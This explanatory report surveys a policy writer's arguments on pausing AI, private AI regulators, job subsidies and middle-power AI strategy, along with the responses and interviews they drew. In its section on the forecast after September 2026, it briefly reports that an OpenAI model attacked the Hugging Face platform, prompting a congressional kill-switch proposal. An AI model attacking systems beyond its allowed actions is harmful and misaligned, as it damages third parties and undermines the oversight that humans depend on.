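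One commenter objected to the claim that a politically realistic pause would lack export controls, and quoted the export-control clause in the Sanders bill. The commenter was responding to Krueger's summary of Leicht, which is less exact than Leicht's essay. Leicht had mentioned the clause and called it inadequate, because supply chains can move over time and other countries can pool the chips they already have. He predicted that a broad coalition would "perhaps" drop an export ban during negotiations. The clause is slight evidence against him, because it shows that the sponsors considered other countries from the start, but the announced bill cannot show which provisions would remain after negotiations.

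### The assumptions behind each case

Leicht had promised an argument that would hold even for readers who care only about preventing catastrophe. It does hold for them if a pause in the United States alone would pass the work to less careful developers without delaying it much. But he wrote only that the industry would "eventually" regroup, and did not estimate how long that would take. A reader who expects the present course to end in extinction might accept less careful developers in exchange for a five-year delay. Leicht's answer to such readers was that he does not believe the present course leads to extinction, which is the point they dispute.

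Krueger's case depends on a national pause becoming international before other countries catch up, and Leicht's objections to Krueger's proposed mechanism are strong. The case also depends on someone using the pause well, and the post does not explain how they would.

They also disagree about why a pause would become popular. A later reply in the same thread argued that a pause is such a large demand that it could succeed only if people broadly understood that AI might replace humanity, and that they would then insist on an international one. Leicht thought jobs and resentment of technology companies could be enough. That spring's state campaigns give his view some support. On 14 April, Maine became the first state to call for a temporary halt to large data centres, amid fears about electricity costs, land use and the environment, Sobhan (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW. By mid-May,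 lawmakers in nine states had proposed statewide moratoriums, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026). A state moratorium is a much smaller demand than a national one, though, since developers can build in a neighbouring state.

### The forecast after September 2026

In March Leicht wrote that the current uptake of the pause idea was "not indicative of lasting political traction". Over the next six months, demands to slow AI down grew louder and came from closer to the centre of the industry. In early June Anthropic said that companies should slow frontier research so that society could adapt, as Sales Prado (2026) reported in *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz*. In July an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and members of Congress responded with a proposal that Platformer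 described in *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. By the end of that month prominent people in AI had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Wright (2026) discussed the letter on his podcast with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as part of a "striking AI vibe shift".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), which questions in its title whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Leicht and Singer published their piece on slowing AI development on 15 September.

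Krueger was right that the political climate would change quickly. Leicht's claim that a pause movement had no moderate counterpart also looks weaker now, because a slowdown led by the companies is a more moderate version of what the protesters wanted. Elmore and Wright discussed whether the July letter had asked for too little. This doesn't show that the protesters caused the change. The German news agency dpa, in Abendzeitung's *Amerikanische KI-Bosse für verlangsamte Entwicklung* (2026), linked the developers' shift to a recent incident, and some developers had been open to a slowdown before Leicht wrote his essay. The announcement of the Sanders bill quoted both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to slow down or pause if other countries did the same.

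That condition is the coordination problem at the centre of Leicht's essay, and the executives' statements did not solve it. The executives were asking for companies to slow down, which is much less than a halt imposed by law. His narrower forecast, that Congress would not adopt a pause that safety advocates should want, therefore still held after September, although interest in the idea had not faded as he had suggested it would.

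Krueger's section-by-section reply and Transformer's interview are good evidence that Leicht's opponents think they need to answer his arguments. Neither identifies a legislator or a funder who changed course because of him. Some of the people he warned against building a movement carried on anyway. Transformer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February 2026, and that Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the following month.

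## Joint work, interviews and citations

Other writers and institutions have taken up Leicht's work without trying to rebut it. His closest collaborator among them is Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Leicht first engaged with Ball as a critic in March 2025, and the two published a joint essay on AI and jobs in June 2026.

### Ball's private regulators

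Ball proposed on Hyperdimensional that states license private organisations to set safety and security standards for AI. Developers could choose whether to join. A private regulator would audit participants every year, and those it certified would be immune from all tort liability in that state, so people could not sue them for harm their models caused. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The state could also withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, which would expose every developer it covered to lawsuits. Ball hoped this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

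He had come to see lawsuits as one of the most severe risks to AI innovation, and he thought they were a poor way to make AI safe. Judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which the best experts disagree. A developer that discovered an unlikely but serious danger might even keep quiet about it so that it could later argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2025), a think tank that republishes Ball's posts, dates the proposal to 20 March 2025 in *Putting Private AI Governance into Action*. Less than a month later, Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a narrower protection for developers, against liability for what their customers do with the models.

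In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht called the proposal strong and shared Ball's preference for letting markets guide AI. But he doubted that the threat of lawsuits would restrain a company that believed it was about to change the world. Such a company could stay out of the scheme, and a private regulator would have no power to stop it from releasing a model. The government would therefore still need its own experts for the most dangerous cases. Leicht worried that it would not keep them, because private bodies would handle the everyday questions that give politicians a reason to pay for such expertise.

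He also expected national security concerns to interfere with private auditing. Developers working closely with the government could argue that their secrets were too sensitive to show a private auditor, which would exempt them from rules that still bound their competitors. If the government instead required auditors to meet strict security standards, few new ones could afford to enter the market, and officials would in effect choose who regulated AI.

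His last objection was to how the proposal relied on liability law. Developers would join only if the alternative was bad enough, so the scheme would work best if nobody fixed the law, which Ball considered unreasonable. Every other new technology would then remain subject to it too.

Leicht repeated much of this argument in *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in the magazine The Dispatch the week the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. He discussed SB 813, a California bill based on the same idea, which a legislative committee had put on hold. He compared the private regulators to the credit rating agencies that gave risky loans good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and whose methods came under scrutiny only afterward. He thought states could still try private governance as long as they also built up their own expertise.

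In March 2026 he proposed an alternative to a pause. The plan includes a supervised market of independent assessors and looks much like Ball's idea with that condition attached.

### AI and jobs

In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) began from the view that nobody can know how AI will affect work. They opposed policies that would freeze the present labour market, such as bans on automation or mandatory reviews before layoffs. Citing research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, they argued that Europe's strict job protections make firms reluctant to try anything new, because they cannot easily let people go if the experiment fails. But they thought cautious measures alone would lose to populist ones. Polls show that voters fear automation, want to work for a living and have little interest in a universal basic income.

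Leicht and Ball wanted governments to do three things at once. One was to tax human labour and AI more equally. American employers pay payroll tax on wages, while the tax code favours investment in AI infrastructure, so a firm may choose an AI agent over a junior employee for tax reasons alone. They would shift part of the tax burden from payrolls to AI investment without raising total tax revenue. They also supported worker training, somewhat reluctantly. They were sceptical of most retraining programmes but viewed local ones more favourably when run with employers who already need the skills.

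Leicht and Ball considered better measurement the most important of the three. The US statistical agencies still rely heavily on surveys and interviews, while the AI companies can see which tasks people give to their models. Leicht and Ball wanted the companies to share this data with the government, as they might share information about cyber threats. They did not want to leave the interpretation to the companies, whose revenue depends on selling AI to offices.

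Their boldest proposal was to subsidise junior jobs. In its simplest form, an employer could deduct 50 per cent of the wage of someone starting a first job or entering a new industry. The share would fall by ten percentage points a year, and the scheme would expire after perhaps a decade. The government could limit it to the industries or occupations where its statistics showed a problem.

The case for the subsidy is that hiring decisions that make sense for one firm can be bad for the economy. Junior staff often cost a firm more than they bring in at first, and firms hire them partly to have experienced people later. If AI can do the junior work, each firm saves money by skipping a round of hiring. A firm may skip one merely because it expects better AI soon. If it was wrong, it can start hiring again, but a graduate who has spent those years out of work can't recover so easily. Firms would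 also have less reason to find out what young people can do alongside AI. Leicht and Ball added the political worry that people who had trained and borrowed for careers that no longer existed might turn against the society that had promised them those careers.

They admitted that employers might game the subsidy and that firms might not need human overseers at all, in which case they thought the subsidy would probably be neither desirable nor effective. They also argued that if work as people know it was ending, the subsidy could be a first step towards broader measures such as job guarantees. This is in tension with their warning against job guarantees earlier in the essay, although they suggested them here only as a fallback.

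The subsidy may also be too small. American employers can already deduct wages from their taxable profits, so the proposal makes sense only as an additional deduction. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting half of a $60,000 salary a second time would save the employer $6,300 in the first year and $1,260 in the fifth. A firm with no taxable profit would save nothing that year. If an AI agent can do most of the job for far less than the salary, a discount of about a tenth is unlikely to change the employer's decision. Leicht and Ball did call this version naive, and said their expertise was in identifying what a policy must achieve, not in its technical design.

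To pay for all this, they would raise the corporate income tax, because it brings in money whether the profits from AI go to chip makers, AI developers or the firms that use AI. They rejected a "token tax" on AI use because it would penalise firms for giving staff the tools to stay competitive. They also opposed government stakes in AI developers. Their own plan to tax AI investment also singles out AI, though they meant it to leave firms that employ many people no worse off.

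A point-by-point commentary on the essay appeared within a day. The blog reallyducksoup reposted it in *Betting on Humans* (2026), crediting "Zvi" and "DWAtV", almost certainly Zvi Mowshowitz and his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. He welcomed equal tax treatment and better measurement, but was even more sceptical about retraining than Leicht and Ball were. He liked the junior subsidy, partly because two people so wary of intervention had proposed it. But he warned that firms might replace older staff with subsidised younger ones, and that choosing which industries qualify invites corruption.

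Mowshowitz disagreed more sharply about taxes. Leicht and Ball had dismissed a consumption tax because voters would see it on every bill. Mowshowitz considered it the efficient answer, thought a government could make it fair to poorer people, and pointed to the economic damage that corporate taxes do. He also doubted the essay's premise, because he expected most jobs either to vanish or to become "rather fully fake" and thought no change in the tax code would prevent that.

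Leicht addressed a similar doubt that August in his interview with Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk. Schneider suggested that the subsidy was a bet on white-collar jobs that might disappear. Leicht conceded that it might be "a bridge to nowhere". But he argued that a country facing mass unemployment would still be glad to have a working system for subsidising jobs, because many people who study the question think voters would prefer a job guarantee to handouts.

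In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment could cause a political crisis, well before the 10 or 20 per cent that some people in AI predict. He thought a few local layoffs would be enough, because they would fit stories that politicians already tell about tech oligarchs and coastal elites. Firms, he said, were already blaming AI for layoffs that had little to do with it. He expected young office workers to attract wider sympathy than displaced steelworkers had, because so many voters have children who hope for that kind of career. They would also be harder to compensate, since early retirement is some help to a steelworker of 55, but a graduate of 23 wants a career and has little use for a guaranteed wage in the same job.

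He expected most politicians to avoid the subject until the November 2026 midterm elections were over and polls showed how much voters had cared about AI. He thought the new Congress would then feel it had to act in 2027. He also predicted that professions such as law and accountancy would lobby for rules that reserve their work for humans. He did not think such rules would last, because people would get nearly the same service from a chatbot with a disclaimer that its answers are not legal advice.

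### What middle powers could do

In the summer of 2026, Leicht gave the fullest account of his views on middle powers to Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI and other global problems. He told Reed that countries without frontier models will by default suffer AI's harms and get few of its benefits. To avoid this, he said, they need something American developers want.

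In the long run, he thought, that could be industry. An AI system that designs robots still needs a factory that can build them, test changes quickly and send back data on what worked. He advised governments to modernise such factories and to screen foreign investors, who may know better than the owners what the factories will be worth. Until then, countries need access to the best models, and he again recommended "compute for access", the exchange of data centres for guaranteed AI services that he had proposed in February.

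He was more specific about terms this time, saying that the host country's firms should get the same models as American firms. A country would have a good offer to make if it could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years. He advised governments to deal with the companies rather than Washington, because the US government tends to bring unrelated demands into a negotiation. In December 2025, for example, it brought up food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain. A company that depends on a foreign data centre also has a reason to lobby Washington on the host country's behalf.

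Reed did not think the United States was reliable enough for this. He said a company would be powerless to refuse if the government ordered it to cut off foreign customers, and that such an order would be most likely in a crisis, when access mattered most. He mentioned a Wired report about Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Washington was then keeping off the market. According to the report, the government had acted partly because Anthropic had given a South Korean company access to a related model.

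Leicht replied that Fable was a poor example, because Americans could not use it either. He wanted the deals to prevent a different situation, in which American firms have plentiful frontier AI and allied firms don't. He thought a model safe enough to sell to any American business couldn't be much of a security risk in Britain or Japan, so Washington would usually grant allies an exception if someone influential asked. For models restricted on security grounds, he agreed that data centres would not give a country enough leverage. The country would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on its firms' ties to China.

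This answer is reasonable for ordinary commercial access, but it concedes much of Reed's point about a crisis. It also depends on AI companies having allies in Washington. Leicht had warned in December about Anthropic's friction with the administration, and he told Reed that the lobbying would ideally include companies in better standing.

Reed then asked why middle powers shouldn't build a frontier model of their own. Leicht estimated that this would cost a group of countries about $500 billion over four years and take some three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. His ideal group was the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. On the first day, they would give all the money, with no way to withdraw it, to a company that works like an American AI lab. Each government would deal with the company through one representative who understands the technology.

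He thought the group could afford the project, but he saw serious obstacles. It would need American chips, and at first probably American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. The group could threaten to hold back equipment that chip makers depend on, such as machines from the Dutch company ASML. Washington might also not bother to stop the project if it expected it to fail like earlier ones. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out at first to protect their relations with the United States. He expected the price to rise by at least $100 billion within six months.

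Reed suggested a cheaper plan, an open model that stays a few months behind the best American ones. He thought Washington might even welcome it as an alternative to Chinese open models. Leicht disagreed, because American companies would have only about four months to profit from each advance before a free rival appeared, and terrorists would gain the same dangerous abilities on that schedule. He also doubted that anyone could stay that close once developers stopped releasing their best models publicly, and argued that a model that is always behind would do little for a country that fears what rivals could do with a short lead.

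The transcript shows that Leicht was more cautious about this project, and had changed his position less since February, than Reed's summary of the interview suggests. The summary gives the impression that he wanted middle powers to start it, but he said he was "not sold" on it and expected that it would never happen. He still preferred a division of labour in which America builds the models and its allies contribute what they are good at. He would switch only if Washington blocked such deals and allied governments really wanted a model of their own. But he agreed with Reed on the main point, that a country has to build frontier AI to be certain of having it, and that everything else is a hedge.

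### Slowing AI down

Both interviewers also asked about slowing AI development. Leicht still opposed a pause but was open to milder measures. He told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to banning or slowing closed loops of recursive self-improvement, in which a company's AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement, because no government could keep track of the risks. On ChinaTalk he said a coordinated slowdown might be good if it moved computing power from training new models to using existing ones.

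His main objection to an international version was that even an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because frontier development is among the few areas where the United States is clearly ahead. China could use the time to improve its chip industry. A fair treaty would therefore have to limit Chinese chip-making as well, which inspectors would find very hard to check.

He also explained to Schneider why anger about jobs might not help people who fear catastrophe. Voters facing 10 per cent unemployment would want to stop companies from *using* AI everywhere. A law that did this could still let companies develop more powerful systems internally, where he saw some of the worst dangers.

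In September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Leicht and Singer answered questions about it for Carnegie's blog. Leicht said that for it to work, the companies would first need to agree on what a slower pace means, for example a limit on what models can do or on the share of computing power that goes into new ones. Someone would then have to check compliance. He thought the obvious choice was independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages. Finally, the government would have to allow companies to coordinate, turn their agreement into law so that none could defect, and seek a similar arrangement abroad. Donald Trump had shown no interest, and Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time.

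His co-author, Scott Singer, was more hopeful about China. Beijing had dismissed the companies' warnings as fearmongering, but he thought its position might change once Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also pointed out that methods for verifying such an agreement are still at an early stage.

Several of Leicht's newsletter themes appear in these answers, including independent assessors, companies' reasons to defect and the difficulty of getting a political coalition to finish what it starts. For Carnegie's readers, he used them to explain current events and left out the advice to particular camps that is typical of his Substack. The article shows that a large foreign-policy institution was willing to publish these ideas under its name, though not that Carnegie picked them up independently, since Leicht works there.

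### Praise and independent use

Most of the published praise for the newsletter comes from people who were working with Leicht or introducing him. Ball called it "excellent" when he sent the joint essay to his own subscribers. Reed and Schneider used the same word at the start of their interviews with Leicht, and Reed added that he can write things that "somehow sound both secret and obvious". Guests usually get a friendly introduction. Ball's decision to put his name to a joint policy programme is better evidence of regard, as are the long interviews in which both hosts argued with Leicht's answers. FAI also posted the opening of the joint essay on its website as *Betting on Humans* (2026), but it had done the same with Ball's earlier work.

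Independent citations seem to be few and come from blogs and newsletters, with no clear example in a think-tank report, an academic paper or a large news outlet. Mowshowitz's commentary is the most substantial, because he assessed each proposal and rejected some. Another blogger, writing about the attempt to override state AI laws, cited Leicht on how safety advocates should respond to a draft by Ball that seemed designed to win them over. Both cases also involve Ball's work, so they are weaker evidence of Leicht's own influence.

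Leicht gave 80,000 Hours one possible reason why public citations might matter less than before. He recalled Ball's description of the debate over SB 1047 as a "republic of letters", in which people argued in public essays and posts. Since then, he said, many of those writers had taken jobs at AI companies and in governments, and more of the important information had become secret. He still thought writing from outside was useful, especially to readers in other countries, who may distrust the same argument from an AI company or an intelligence service.
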